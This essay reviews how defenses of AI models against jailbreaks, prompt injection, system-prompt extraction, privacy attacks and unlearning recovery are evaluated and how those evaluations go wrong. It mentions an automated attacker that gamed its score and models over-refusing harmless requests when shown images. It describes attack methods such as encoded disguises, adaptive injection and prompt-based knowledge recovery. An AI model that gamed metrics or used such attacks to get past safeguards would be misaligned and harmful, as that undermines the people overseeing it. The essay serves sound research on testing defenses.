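In an earlier paper, *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), who also ran the guardrail study, attached a picture of a typed sentence about a mountain landscape, unrelated to any of the requests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, disguise A succeeded 83% of the time both with no defense and with ECSO alone. Adding the picture to ECSO lowered the success rate to 10%. A blank white image lowered it to 14%, so the drop did not depend on ECSO finding anything useful in the picture.

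In the group's version of ECSO, a request without an image skips steps 2 to 4, and the user gets the first answer. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all 100 answers with ECSO and no image were identical to the undefended answers. The defense therefore runs only when the request includes an image. This explains part of the result, because comparing requests with and without an image also compares a model that has a working defense with one that doesn't.

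The guardrail study rescored the same answers with a stricter judge. For disguise A on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, attack success was then 68% without the image and 5% with it, still a fall of 63 points. Across five hosted models and two disguises, nine of the ten falls were larger than 20 points. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with disguise A, where the company's own filter had already stopped nearly every attack.

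### Why the rival explanation was plausible

An image may make a model more likely to refuse, whatever defense is used. If so, attacks would succeed less often when an image is present, and the researchers would wrongly credit ECSO for the drop.

They had good reason to take this seriously, because their own undefended models behaved that way on harmless requests:

| Hosted model, no defense | Harmless requests refused, text only | Harmless requests refused, with the image |
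|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 20% |

Adding ECSO hardly changed these figures. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, refused 79% of harmless requests with the image alone and 81% with the image and ECSO.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, then tested the effect of an image alone by attaching a blank one to requests with no defense in the system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2% of neutral requests with or without the image, but its refusals of harmless requests that merely look harmful rose from 12% to 63%. With the image, attack success for undisguised harmful requests fell from 18% to zero on Claude and from 11% to 5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An image alone can thus produce the same kind of improvement that the researchers had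 credited to ECSO, at least for undisguised requests.

In the guardrail study's tests with disguised requests, the image alone changed the attack success rate of the undefended hosted models by between −9 and +4 points. ECSO with the image lowered the rate by up to 63 points, so the image's separate effect could account for only a small part of the reduction.

The image and ECSO could still interact. The model sees the image in step 2, when it judges its own answer. If images make a model more cautious, it may flag more answers at that step, and ECSO will then rewrite more of them. The image would then have little effect without ECSO and a large effect with it, but the cause would still be the model's sensitivity to images. Testing the image without ECSO cannot rule this out. A checkpoint that does not react to images can help, because it has no such sensitivity for ECSO to amplify.

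### The control on two open-weight checkpoints

The researchers used two checkpoints, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Both are open-weight models, which the researchers ran themselves with no company's filter around them.

With ECSO in place, adding the unrelated image lowered attack success by 43 points on InternVL3-8B and 37 points on Pixtral-12B. On harmless requests with no defense, adding an image raised the refusal rate by 7 points on InternVL3-8B and lowered it by 2 points on Pixtral-12B, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the effects they reported occur at full strength on checkpoints with no measurable sensitivity to images. For that reason, they ran several later experiments on these two checkpoints.

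The study used an absent-rival control. If images had lowered attack success only by making the models refuse more, attack success should have fallen little on checkpoints where images do not increase refusals.

The researchers could not have used just any open-weight model as the control, because these models react differently to a blank image. *The Uncontrolled Variable* tested five of them with the same harmless but harmful-looking requests and the same blank image. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals rose by 32 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, as much as on some hosted models. They rose by 9 points on Gemma-3-12B and 7 on InternVL3-8B, stayed level on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and fell by 1 on Pixtral-12B. Four of the five share a single rough label for their level of safety training, yet their changes ranged from 0 to +32 points. The label therefore does not predict which checkpoints will react, and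 researchers have to measure whether a given checkpoint lacks the rival effect.

### How strong is the argument?

The control compares the defense effect, measured on disguised harmful requests, with the sensitivity to images, measured on harmless requests. The first is a change in successful attacks, and the second is a change in refusals. A model might react to images on one kind of request but not the other.

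Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image barely affected Pixtral-12B's refusals of harmless requests but raised attack success on undisguised harmful requests from 48% to 81%. This checkpoint therefore can't be described as generally insensitive to images. But because the image made the model comply more often with harmful requests, it cannot explain why harmful answers became rarer, as the rival explanation would require.

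The guardrail study contains a closer comparison, which uses the same outcome and the same kind of request on both sides. With no defense, adding the image changed the success rate of the disguised attacks as follows:

- InternVL3-8B, disguise A: from 57% to 50%
- InternVL3-8B, disguise B: from 39% to 50%
- Pixtral-12B, disguise A: from 60% to 53%
- Pixtral-12B, disguise B: from 51% to 43%

The image alone lowered attack success by at most 8 points, far less than 43 or 37, and in one case attack success rose by 11. This seems to me better evidence against the rival explanation than the harmless requests are, although it can't address the possible interaction in step 2. The harmless requests help somewhat with that interaction, since a model that became more cautious when given an image would probably refuse more of them.

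The harmless-request result is also imprecise. *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports that the refusal rate rose from 48% to 55% on InternVL3-8B and fell from 4% to 2% on Pixtral-12B. With the image, InternVL3-8B refused 13 requests that it had answered before and answered 6 that it had refused. With only 100 requests, the true rise could be as large as about 15 points, which would still be a poor match for a fall of 43 points.

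Those shifts come from a blank image, whereas the main ECSO results come from the picture of a sentence. If the control reuses the same measurements, its two halves use different images. This could matter because Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 79% of harmless requests with the sentence and 62% with the blank image.

The choice of checkpoints makes the result look somewhat stronger. Zhang and colleagues had also tried ECSO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which would have qualified as a control because adding an image does not change its refusals of harmless requests. On that model, the image lowered attack success by only 13 points with disguise A and 7 with disguise B. The same paper reports falls of 45 and 24 points on InternVL3-8B, and 46 and 22 on Pixtral-12B. Leaving Qwen out does not invalidate the control, since one good case is enough to show that the effect can occur without a change in refusals of harmless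 requests. The claim that the effect occurs at full strength is weaker, because the size of the effect depends on the checkpoint and the disguise.

### Which text did ECSO receive?

Steps 2, 3 and 4 of ECSO each include the text of the user's request. When the request is disguised, an evaluator has both the disguised text that the attacker sends and the plain request from the benchmark. The more serious problem was that the group's test program had put the plain request into all three steps.

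A real-world defender never has the plain version of the request. If it did, the disguise would already have failed. The researchers call this setup the *granted* protocol because the evaluation grants the defense information it would not otherwise have. In the *deployable* protocol, every step receives only what the attacker sent. Step 1 is the same in both protocols.

The researchers compared the granted and deployable protocols on seven combinations of hosted model and disguise. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fall shrank from 63 points under the granted protocol to 3 under the deployable one and was no longer significant. Three of the seven combinations still had a significant fall under the deployable protocol, of between 15 and 27 points. The two protocols roughly agreed only on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with disguise B, where the fall was 24 points under the granted protocol and 27 under the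 deployable one.

The results for the two control checkpoints are worse for ECSO. This table gives the attack success rate as the researchers add the image, then ECSO, then the plain request:

| Checkpoint and disguise | No defense, no image | No defense, image | ECSO and image, deployable | ECSO and image, granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, A | 57% | 50% | 48% | 12% |
| InternVL3-8B, B | 39% | 50% | 43% | 26% |
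| Pixtral-12B, A | 60% | 53% | 52% | 29% |
| Pixtral-12B, B | 51% | 43% | 47% | 35% |

Under the deployable protocol, ECSO changes attack success by −2, −7, −1 and +4 points relative to the undefended model with the same image. None of these changes is significant. Under the granted protocol the changes are −38, −24, −24 and −8, and the first three are significant.

For InternVL3-8B with disguise A, the total fall is 45 points, from 57% to 12%. The plain request accounts for 36 of those points, the image for 7, and ECSO for 2. Across all four rows, the falls total 105 points, and the plain request accounts for 88 of them. An independent repeat of these measurements gave similar results.

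### Where the control's own figures come from

The falls of 43 and 37 points must be from the granted protocol, although the passage that reports the control does not name it. In the deployable column, the largest fall from the undefended, image-free rate is 9 points. In the granted column, the falls for disguise A are close to the reported ones, at 45 points on InternVL3-8B and 31 on Pixtral-12B. The earlier decoy paper's figures of 45 and 46 are also close, and a worked example in that paper's appendix includes the plain request in ECSO's later steps.

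So the control showed that a large fall does not require a model that refuses more when it sees an image. It did not show that ECSO caused the fall, because the plain request was present on both control checkpoints as well. In the notation of the additive model, the reading contained two artifacts:

*R* = *P* + *A*(image) + *A*(plain request) + noise.

The researchers chose checkpoints where *A*(image) was small. That choice did not affect *A*(plain request), which came from the test program and was present wherever the program was used. Changing checkpoints can only reveal causes that differ between them.

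The decoy paper's other controls had the same limitation, because none of them changed the text that ECSO received. Zhang and colleagues tested different images, open-weight models and another kind of disguise. Each was a sensible check on a particular rival explanation, and the effect persisted in all of them.

The control gives a different result with deployable figures. ECSO has no significant effect on either checkpoint where the rival explanation does not apply, but it still has some effect on three hosted models that refused more harmless requests when an image was included. This pattern does not rule out the rival explanation for those three models. It could also mean that ECSO works better on some models than on others.

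In a later run on GPT-4o-mini, ECSO with the image lowered the success of disguise A from 53% to 25% under the deployable protocol. In the same run, the image without ECSO changed attack success by −4 to +6 points across the four combinations, and none of these changes was significant. The image alone therefore doesn't explain ECSO's benefit on GPT-4o-mini, though an interaction in step 2 might.

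### How the plain request lowered attack success

The researchers recorded in advance a prediction that the plain request would matter most in step 2, where the model decides whether its answer is harmful. They then supplied the plain request to one step at a time and left the disguised text in the others.

The prediction was wrong. Supplying it in step 2 changed attack success by −3, +3, −3 and +4 points across the four combinations, and supplying it in step 3 did no better. Supplying it in step 4, where the model writes the final answer, lowered the success of disguise A from 48% to 30% on InternVL3-8B and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral-12B. With disguise B, no single step had a significant effect, so the explanation is well supported only for disguise A.

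The plain request replaced the attack rather than making ECSO better at detecting it. In step 4, the model received an openly harmful request with an instruction to be ethical, and it often refused. The evaluation therefore scored the defense on a different input from the one the attacker sent. This may also be why the granted protocol helped InternVL3-8B more than Pixtral-12B, because with no defense InternVL3-8B refuses 96 of 100 undisguised harmful requests and Pixtral-12B refuses only 14.

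The mistake is easy to make. The test program had only one field for the prompt, so it could not distinguish the benchmark's request from the attacker's version. The researchers also read the code of a widely used benchmark and four other test programs. The benchmark stores both versions side by side without marking which is which. One program stores the plain request but never uses it, and another keeps the two versions separate. The researchers found no published result that this error had inflated, apart from their own.

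### Who did the refusing?

The percentages in the study's title concern a related problem, which is how to divide credit for refusals between the guardrail and the model. When the guardrail blocks a request, a fixed message replaces the model's answer, so the evaluator can count the blocks exactly and then count the refusals the model wrote itself. The guardrail's share is the number of blocks divided by the total number of refusals.

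The researchers placed WildGuard, a guardrail that classifies text, in front of InternVL3-8B. With disguise A and the deployable protocol, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 requests and the model refused another 34, so the guardrail accounted for 45% of the 62 requests stopped. Across both checkpoints and both disguises, its share was between 41% and 45%. When WildGuard received the plain request, it blocked 98 and the model refused 1, which raised the guardrail's share to 99%.

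The 0% comes from undisguised requests that arrived inside an image, none of which WildGuard blocked. InternVL3-8B itself refused 91 of 100, and attack success was 7% with WildGuard and 8% without it. A results table that left out the 8% would make the guarded system look very safe. On Pixtral-12B, which refuses far less on its own, attack success was 59% with WildGuard and 60% without it. When the same requests arrived as text, WildGuard cut Pixtral-12B's attack success from 45% to zero.

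This count works only for defenses that block. ECSO rewrites answers and leaves no fixed message to count, so the researchers had to compare protocols instead.

A guardrail that blocks none of 100 harmful requests presented as images might be a poor detector, or it might not be receiving the images at all. To investigate, the researchers repeated the test with 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 harmless requests that look harmful. When the requests were presented as text, WildGuard blocked 13 of the ordinary ones and 78 of the harmful-looking ones. Llama Guard 3, another text-only guardrail, blocked 1 and 10. When all 300 requests, including the harmful ones, were presented as images, neither guardrail blocked any.

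Even the false alarms had disappeared. The zero counts alone do not show whether the guardrails received the images, because a detector that received them and never reacted would produce the same counts. The code shows that they did not receive them, since both guardrails accept only text and the test program removes the image before calling them.

The harmless requests were also a check on GuardReasoner-VL, a guardrail that does accept images. It blocked 99 of the 100 harmful images, but a guardrail that blocked everything would do at least as well. GuardReasoner-VL blocked only 11 of the ordinary harmless images, so it was distinguishing them from the harmful ones. However, it also blocked 81 of the harmless requests that look harmful.

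## Could a stronger attack have found the same error?

A stronger attack would not have exposed the main error in the guardrail study, although researchers usually find out that a defense is weaker than reported by attacking it harder. The test program gave WildGuard the plain request instead of the disguised one, so WildGuard would have blocked the same 98 requests out of 100 however good the disguise was. Anyone who tried better disguises would have found that attack success never rose above 2%, and would have become more confident in a false result.

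A measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. If one attack succeeds on 3 of 100 requests, a stronger one might succeed on 60, and testing stronger attacks is the way to find out. The benefit of a defense is measured by comparing attack success with and without it. That measurement is wrong whenever something besides the defense differs between the two conditions, and a stronger attack doesn't remove the difference. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe earlier work on faulty evaluations as a diagnosis of weak attacks, and point out that their own error appeared with the attack, prompts, defense and judge all unchanged.

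### Defenses that only obstructed the attack

Much of what researchers know about weak attacks comes from image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image altered so slightly that people barely notice, but a classifier mislabels it. The usual attack calculates the *gradient*, which is the direction of pixel changes that increases the classifier's error fastest. It changes the pixels a little in that direction and repeats the process many times, keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

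*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine learning conference, whose developers had argued that they would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine interfered with the gradient by making it impossible to calculate, random, or too small or too large to use. Attacks that relied on the gradient therefore failed to find images that fooled the classifier, even though such images still existed. Attacks that worked around this problem broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other one partly. The remaining two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the claims made for them held up.

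A weak attack can also lead researchers to credit the wrong part of a defense. One of the seven defenses, thermometer encoding, converts pixel values into a coarser code. Its developers combined it with training on adversarial examples and reported that the classifier was right on 80% of images under attack. The stronger attack reduced this to 30%. A classifier with adversarial training but no encoding scored about 50%, so the encoding seemed to have made the classifier less robust. Finding this required both the stronger attack and the comparison without the encoding.

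Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing because the attack itself is flawed. One check is to remove the limit on how much the attack may change the image. An attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every classifier should fail every time. If the attack succeeds on less than 100% of the images, it is not working properly against that defense. This is a positive control on the attack, because the researcher knows in advance that success is possible.

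### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

The unlimited-attack check catches only gross failures. An attack could pass it easily and still miss every adversarial example within the limit. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a more demanding positive control, which keeps the limit and alters the defended model so that a successful attack must exist. For a typical classifier, it works like this:

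1. Take one test image and remove the classifier's last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label. Leave the rest of the network unchanged.
2. Make two sets of altered copies of the image. The copies in one set stay well inside the limit, and the copies in the other are exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original image and the inside copies, and another label to the copies at the limit. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
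4. Run the original attack on the altered classifier. Every copy at the limit is now a valid adversarial example, since it obeys the rules and gets a different label from the original image. An adequate attack should find one.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack tried. If these succeed nearly as often, the test was too easy to mean much.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 95%. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and the team then broke the other two.

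One of those two had reported 60.15% accuracy under attack, but its attack scored only 4% on the test. This was because a programming error let some of the classifier's internal statistics keep updating during the attack, which changed the classifier's behavior. After the team fixed the error and ran the attack for more steps, it scored 100% on the test and reduced the defense's accuracy to 1% or less.

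The other defense used a detector to reject manipulated images, and the original attack did not account for it. Such an attack might pass the ordinary test by luck if the detector rarely flags the altered classifier's images. For defenses with detectors, Zimmermann and colleagues added an inverted test, which requires the attack to find an adversarial example that the detector flags. The original attack scored 26% on the ordinary test and 63% on the inverted one. An attack that accounted for the detector scored 99% and reduced the defense's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

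Failing the test doesn't show that a defense is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to finding a mistake in a proof, after which the theorem may still be true but nobody has a reason to believe it. The test matters only when an attack has failed, because a successful attack already shows that the defense can be broken. Four of the improved attacks they examined broke the defenses they targeted without reaching the pass mark.

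Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one case the test was too easy, because random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but the evaluation used it to move each image away from the label the classifier had chosen instead of the correct label. If the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake, which made the defense look better. The test could not detect this error because the altered classifier is always right about the original image, so the two labels are the same. This control removed the conditions that caused the error, and so removed the error too. The guardrail study had the reverse problem, because its error was also present on the control checkpoints.

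### Attacks on language models

The unlimited-attack check is hard to apply to language models. An attacker who writes the whole prompt can already change anything and may still fail. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that even unconstrained attacks could not break models at the time without considerable manual effort. A failed attack on a language model could therefore mean a good defense or a poor attack, and researchers had lost a simple way to tell which.

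When an attack fails to find an error, the attack is often too weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against either jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get harmful answers from a model, or prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. Most of the original papers on these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing a fixed list of old attacks. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defense that trains a model to ignore injected instructions, attack success rose from 2% to 96%.

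Even those automated attacks were not the strongest available. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in every case. Automated attacks have since matched or beaten human attackers on some tests. In *GPT-Red* (2026), a model trained to attack other models substantially outperformed human testers.

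A stronger attacker can find failures that weaker ones miss, even when the defender stays the same. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon against teams of AI agents in 100 scenarios, with Google's separate filters turned off. When the agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios over 150 tries each. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it resisted in 87, and in only 66 when the agents had up to 320 tries.

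Kurakin and colleagues also gave their injected instructions harmless goals, such as logging a health reading while the user was booking a tutor. A model might refuse an injected instruction to delete someone's files because it recognizes that the action is harmful, even if it would obey other injected instructions. A test with harmful goals would wrongly count that refusal as resistance to prompt injection. Using harmless goals follows the logic of an absent-rival control, but applies it to the test requests instead of the checkpoint. The researchers did not run matched harmful goals, however, so the experiment doesn't measure how much recognizing danger had contributed to earlier results.

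A stronger attack can even create a new measurement error. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their automated attackers learned to raise its score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. Relying on that score alone would have made the defense look worse than it was, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) builds a positive control into its evaluation of a defense for open-weight models. After an attacker removes a model's refusals, the defense is meant to make the model's harmful instructions fail in ways a layperson would not notice. Before measuring how well the defense worked, the researchers required each attack to reduce refusals to 20% or less on a reserved set of requests and to leave the model producing coherent, openly harmful answers. If an attack fell short, they searched for a stronger one and gave the defense no credit. Without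 this step, an attack that had failed to remove the refusals could have made the defense look effective.

*RAISED* (2026), which trains AI agents to resist prompt injection, treats a failed attack just as carefully. The researchers tried an attacker meant to improve by trial and error, but it received no signal about which attempts were better. They did not report the failed runs as a success for the defense, and they limited their claims to attacks written in advance.

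### Errors that no attack can reveal

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that a privacy evaluation can miss a serious failure whatever attack it uses. They studied defenses against *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Evaluators usually reported how many records an attack identified across a whole dataset.

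Aerni and colleagues invented an absurd defense to show what is wrong with measuring attack success across a whole dataset. It outputs 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't, and reveals nothing else, so that person has no privacy. But for a dataset of *N* records, the share of members that any attack correctly identifies can exceed its false alarm rate by at most 1/*N*. With 50,000 records, that is 0.002 percentage points, so even a perfect attacker would appear to do no better than chance. The failure becomes obvious only when the evaluator measures attack success on the most vulnerable record, where it is 100% with no false alarms.

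Real data has a milder form of the same problem. On a standard set of small images, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack identified about 4% of the training images overall, but it identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. Finding that image required training 20,000 models. To reduce the computation, Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 images that they expected to be especially vulnerable, such as mislabeled pictures, and measured the attack on those alone.

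They applied these ideas to five real defenses and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage about tenfold, for different reasons. One defense scrambled the confidence values that the standard attack relies on, and an attack that used only the predicted labels identified almost three times as many members. Another, which trains its final model on synthetic images, had looked like one of the most private of the five, and the team failed to build a stronger attack against it. They exposed its leak by keeping the standard attack and measuring its success on planted images with wrong labels. It identified 72.2% of those in the training data, again with 0.1% false alarms.

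### Two evaluations compared

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) contains a clear case of each error. The researchers put three secrets into a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. An automated attacker tried to extract them in rounds of ten attempts, building on whatever had worked. A scoring program searched each reply for the exact text of the secrets, the bot's name, and long runs of words copied from the prompt. It gave a score between 0 and 1 and counted anything above 0 as a leak. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

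The first case is the "sandwich" defense, which puts security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt. After 25 rounds, only 0.4% of the attacks had produced a leak, and the worst score was 0.05. A simple positive control would not have raised suspicion, because the same attacker had fully extracted the prompt of an undefended chatbot by round 9. When the researchers let the attack on the defended chatbot continue, it reached a score of 0.95 in round 277. Planting a weakness like the one Zimmermann and colleagues use might have shown them that 25 rounds were too few, but only the longer attack could show how badly the defense would fail.

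The second case is an output filter that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. The scoring program found no leaks in 15,000 attacks, and Deep and colleagues concluded that this was the only kind of defense that withstood the attacks. But the filter and the scoring program check for nearly the same thing. The filter blocks replies that repeat a secret verbatim, and when a paraphrased or encoded secret gets past it, the scoring program gives the reply a zero. The result was therefore almost certain before the first attack, and a far more capable attacker would also have scored zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss altered forms of a secret.

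The study lacks a positive control for the scoring program. A researcher could write a reply that reveals a secret in altered form and check whether the program reports a leak. Judging by its description, the program would not, so the 15,000 attacks support only the claim that no secret got out word for word. That claim has some value, because when the researchers removed the filter from a chatbot that kept all its other defenses, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak, though none scored above 0.10.

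It is unknown whether the filter also stops altered secrets, and a longer attack with the same scoring program would not settle this. The attacker selects its best attempts by their scores, so when every attempt scores zero, it has no guidance about what to try next. The researchers would have to improve the scoring before they could learn more about the filter from a stronger attack.

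## Does an attack on an unlearned model recover knowledge or teach it?

An attack can also mislead researchers by supplying what it is supposed to find. This is a serious risk in research on *unlearning*, which tries to rid a trained model of specific knowledge, such as a person's private details or facts that would help someone build a biological weapon. The *forget set* is the data the model should lose, and the *retain set* is the data it should keep.

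One common unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to make the model less likely to produce text from the forget set. Another, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity on forget-set text and keeps it stable on other text. To find out whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, researchers use a *relearning attack*, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and see whether its old test scores come back.

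Attacks on an unlearned model often restore its performance. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues with WMDP-Bio, a set of nearly 1,300 multiple-choice questions about biology that could be misused. The model answered 64.4% correctly before unlearning and 29.9% after unlearning with RMU, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on just five samples from the retain set raised its accuracy back to 62.4%.

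Five samples seem far too few to teach that much biology, so the usual conclusion is that RMU had only hidden the knowledge. But the samples might overlap with the test, or make the model better at multiple-choice questions without teaching it any facts. Researchers can measure such effects with an absent-property control, which runs the same attack on a checkpoint that never had the knowledge. In the additive model, any improvement in that checkpoint is an artifact.

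### A model older than the facts

Feng and colleagues found a simple way to get such a checkpoint. TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark, consists of questions about 200 fictional authors. Its creators invented them after the release of Phi-1.5, a small language model, so Phi-1.5 cannot have learned about them through benchmark contamination (test material leaking into training data).

The team generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each imaginary author. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though facts about one author should not help a model answer questions about another.

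Feng and colleagues attribute the higher score to spurious correlations in the benchmark, which multiple-choice questions can easily contain. The right option may tend to be longer than the wrong ones, or it may be the only one that suits an author's nationality. Phi-1.5 may also have become better at replying with a letter. Any of these would raise the score even if the model still had no facts about the authors in the test, so the higher score doesn't show that fine-tuning taught it any.

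How the questions are split between training and test sets may also matter. With ten questions per author, a random split would put questions about the same author in both sets, and a training question that reveals an author's birthplace might help the model answer a test question about their native language. Keeping all questions about an author in the same set would prevent this.

Another problem is how evaluators score the answers. They can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D or to the full text of each option. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on WMDP-Bio data, the letter scores tended to return to the original level. The text scores did not recover in the same way, especially after NPO, an unlearning method that trains a model to avoid the forget-set answers. A recovery that appears only in the letter scores is weak evidence that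 the model still had the knowledge after unlearning.

The Phi-1.5 experiment shows that a relearning attack can produce an artifact, but it doesn't measure the artifact in Łucki's experiment, which used a different model, different questions and far fewer samples. The rise from 29.9% to 62.4% amounts to more than 400 extra correct answers. Five samples seem unlikely to teach cues that good, though only attacking a checkpoint without the knowledge could settle this.

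### Can a prompt carry the answers?

Attackers can also search for a prompt that brings the knowledge back without changing the weights. Łucki and colleagues used Enhanced GCG, which looks for a single string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to put before every question. They optimized the string on fewer than ten examples, and accuracy on WMDP-Bio reached nearly 55%.

Feng and colleagues suspected that the string might contain the answers. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits of information, so 55% of 1,300 answers takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. Each token is one of about 32,000 possibilities, so it carries about 15 bits, and 100 tokens can hold about 1,500. Even fewer bits would be enough, because guessing gets some answers right. A string with 40% of the answers needs only 1,040 bits, and guessing on the other 60% would add 15 points, bringing the score to 55%.

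But capacity is only an upper limit. A 100-token paragraph about the weather could also hold 1,500 bits, yet it wouldn't contain the answers to a biology test. For a text to carry those answers, the search that produced it would have to obtain and encode them, and the model would have to decode the right one for each question.

The attack searches for a string using fewer than ten examples, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. The answers to other questions could come only from the models used in the search, apart from any cues the questions share. If they came from the unlearned model, it still had the knowledge. The greater concern is that they came from the original model, because the search also favors strings that make the unlearned model's internal activity resemble the original's. However, it compares the two models only on the few examples it was given.

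Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimize a string on that copy. When they put the string in front of questions to the ordinary model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

In this case, the answers could have come from the copy, which had trained on them. But the ordinary model scored well above chance without the string, so the string may instead have helped it use what it had already learned or choose letters more sensibly. The missing control is a string optimized on a copy that never saw the answers. If that string worked equally well, the copy's training on the answers would not explain the effect. Shuffling the four options would also be useful, because a list of correct letters hidden in the string would then stop working.

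In a separate test of Enhanced GCG, the model's accuracy was 53.9% when the team scored its answer letters and 26.3% when they graded its written answers. A hidden list of letters could produce that gap, but so could a string that only improves the model's choice of letters. The gap is therefore a good reason to distrust letter scores, but it is weak evidence that the prompt taught the model biology.

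### Testing facts that the attack cannot teach

Another solution is to design the attack so that it cannot supply the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this with facts that are independent of each other, so that learning some of them is no help in guessing the rest. Their test has three steps:

1. Apply unlearning to all the facts, written as plain text.
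2. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts (628 of them), written as multiple-choice questions.
3. Test it on the remaining 157.

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on four fifths of the facts might restore the remaining fifth if unlearning had suppressed the facts as a group, but should not if it had erased them. For example, if both dates were erased, relearning when Pac-Man came out would not help the model work out whether Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978.

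Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy after this fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Both models get the same practice with the format, so the comparison partly corrects for it. On historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates, the ratio was at least 88% for every unlearning method they tried, at settings that did little damage to other knowledge. Guessing would produce a much lower ratio. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned model scored 25% by guessing, the ratio would be 31%.

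Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years, then ran the attack on a model that had never trained on them. The model's accuracy reached 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. That was the highest score from several settings, which pushes the figure up, so the attack probably taught the model almost nothing.

This control covers only the invented birthdays. The other three datasets contain facts from the model's original training, so no version untrained on them was available. Multiple-choice cues might have raised scores on those datasets, but they would have to lift a model untrained on the facts almost to the level of one trained on them, which seems unlikely when the options are dates a few years apart.

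The model had to learn the birthdays by fine-tuning before they could be unlearned. Two of the three unlearning methods then had recovery ratios below 35%, close to what we would expect, based on the never-exposed checkpoint, if no knowledge remained. RMU's ratio was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts, including TOFU, may make unlearning look better than it is.

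On an earlier version of the birthday data, the attack did recover the information after unlearning. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once, with different birthdays. After they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods with low ratios. They don't explain how so few duplicates had such a large effect.

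Deeb and Roger also built a positive control, a model known to retain knowledge after unlearning. They taught it birthdays with the upper half of its layers frozen, then froze the lower half and applied unlearning to the upper half. The lower layers could not change during unlearning, so they kept whatever they had stored. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. They warn that the attack could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

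In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten of the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. One set named the forgotten authors but asked about other things, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the final test. That test asked the model for the forgotten authors' full names, without multiple-choice options, and counted only exact matches.

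After 50 steps of gradient ascent, relearning with questions that contained the forgotten names brought back none of them, while questions about different authors quickly restored them. This is hard to explain as mainly teaching, because the questions with the names should then have worked better, and nobody can infer one invented author's name from another's. According to Yoon and colleagues, unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard phrase that leads up to a name, such as "The full name of the author is", and had suppressed the name itself much less. Practice with the phrase on other authors was enough to undo this.

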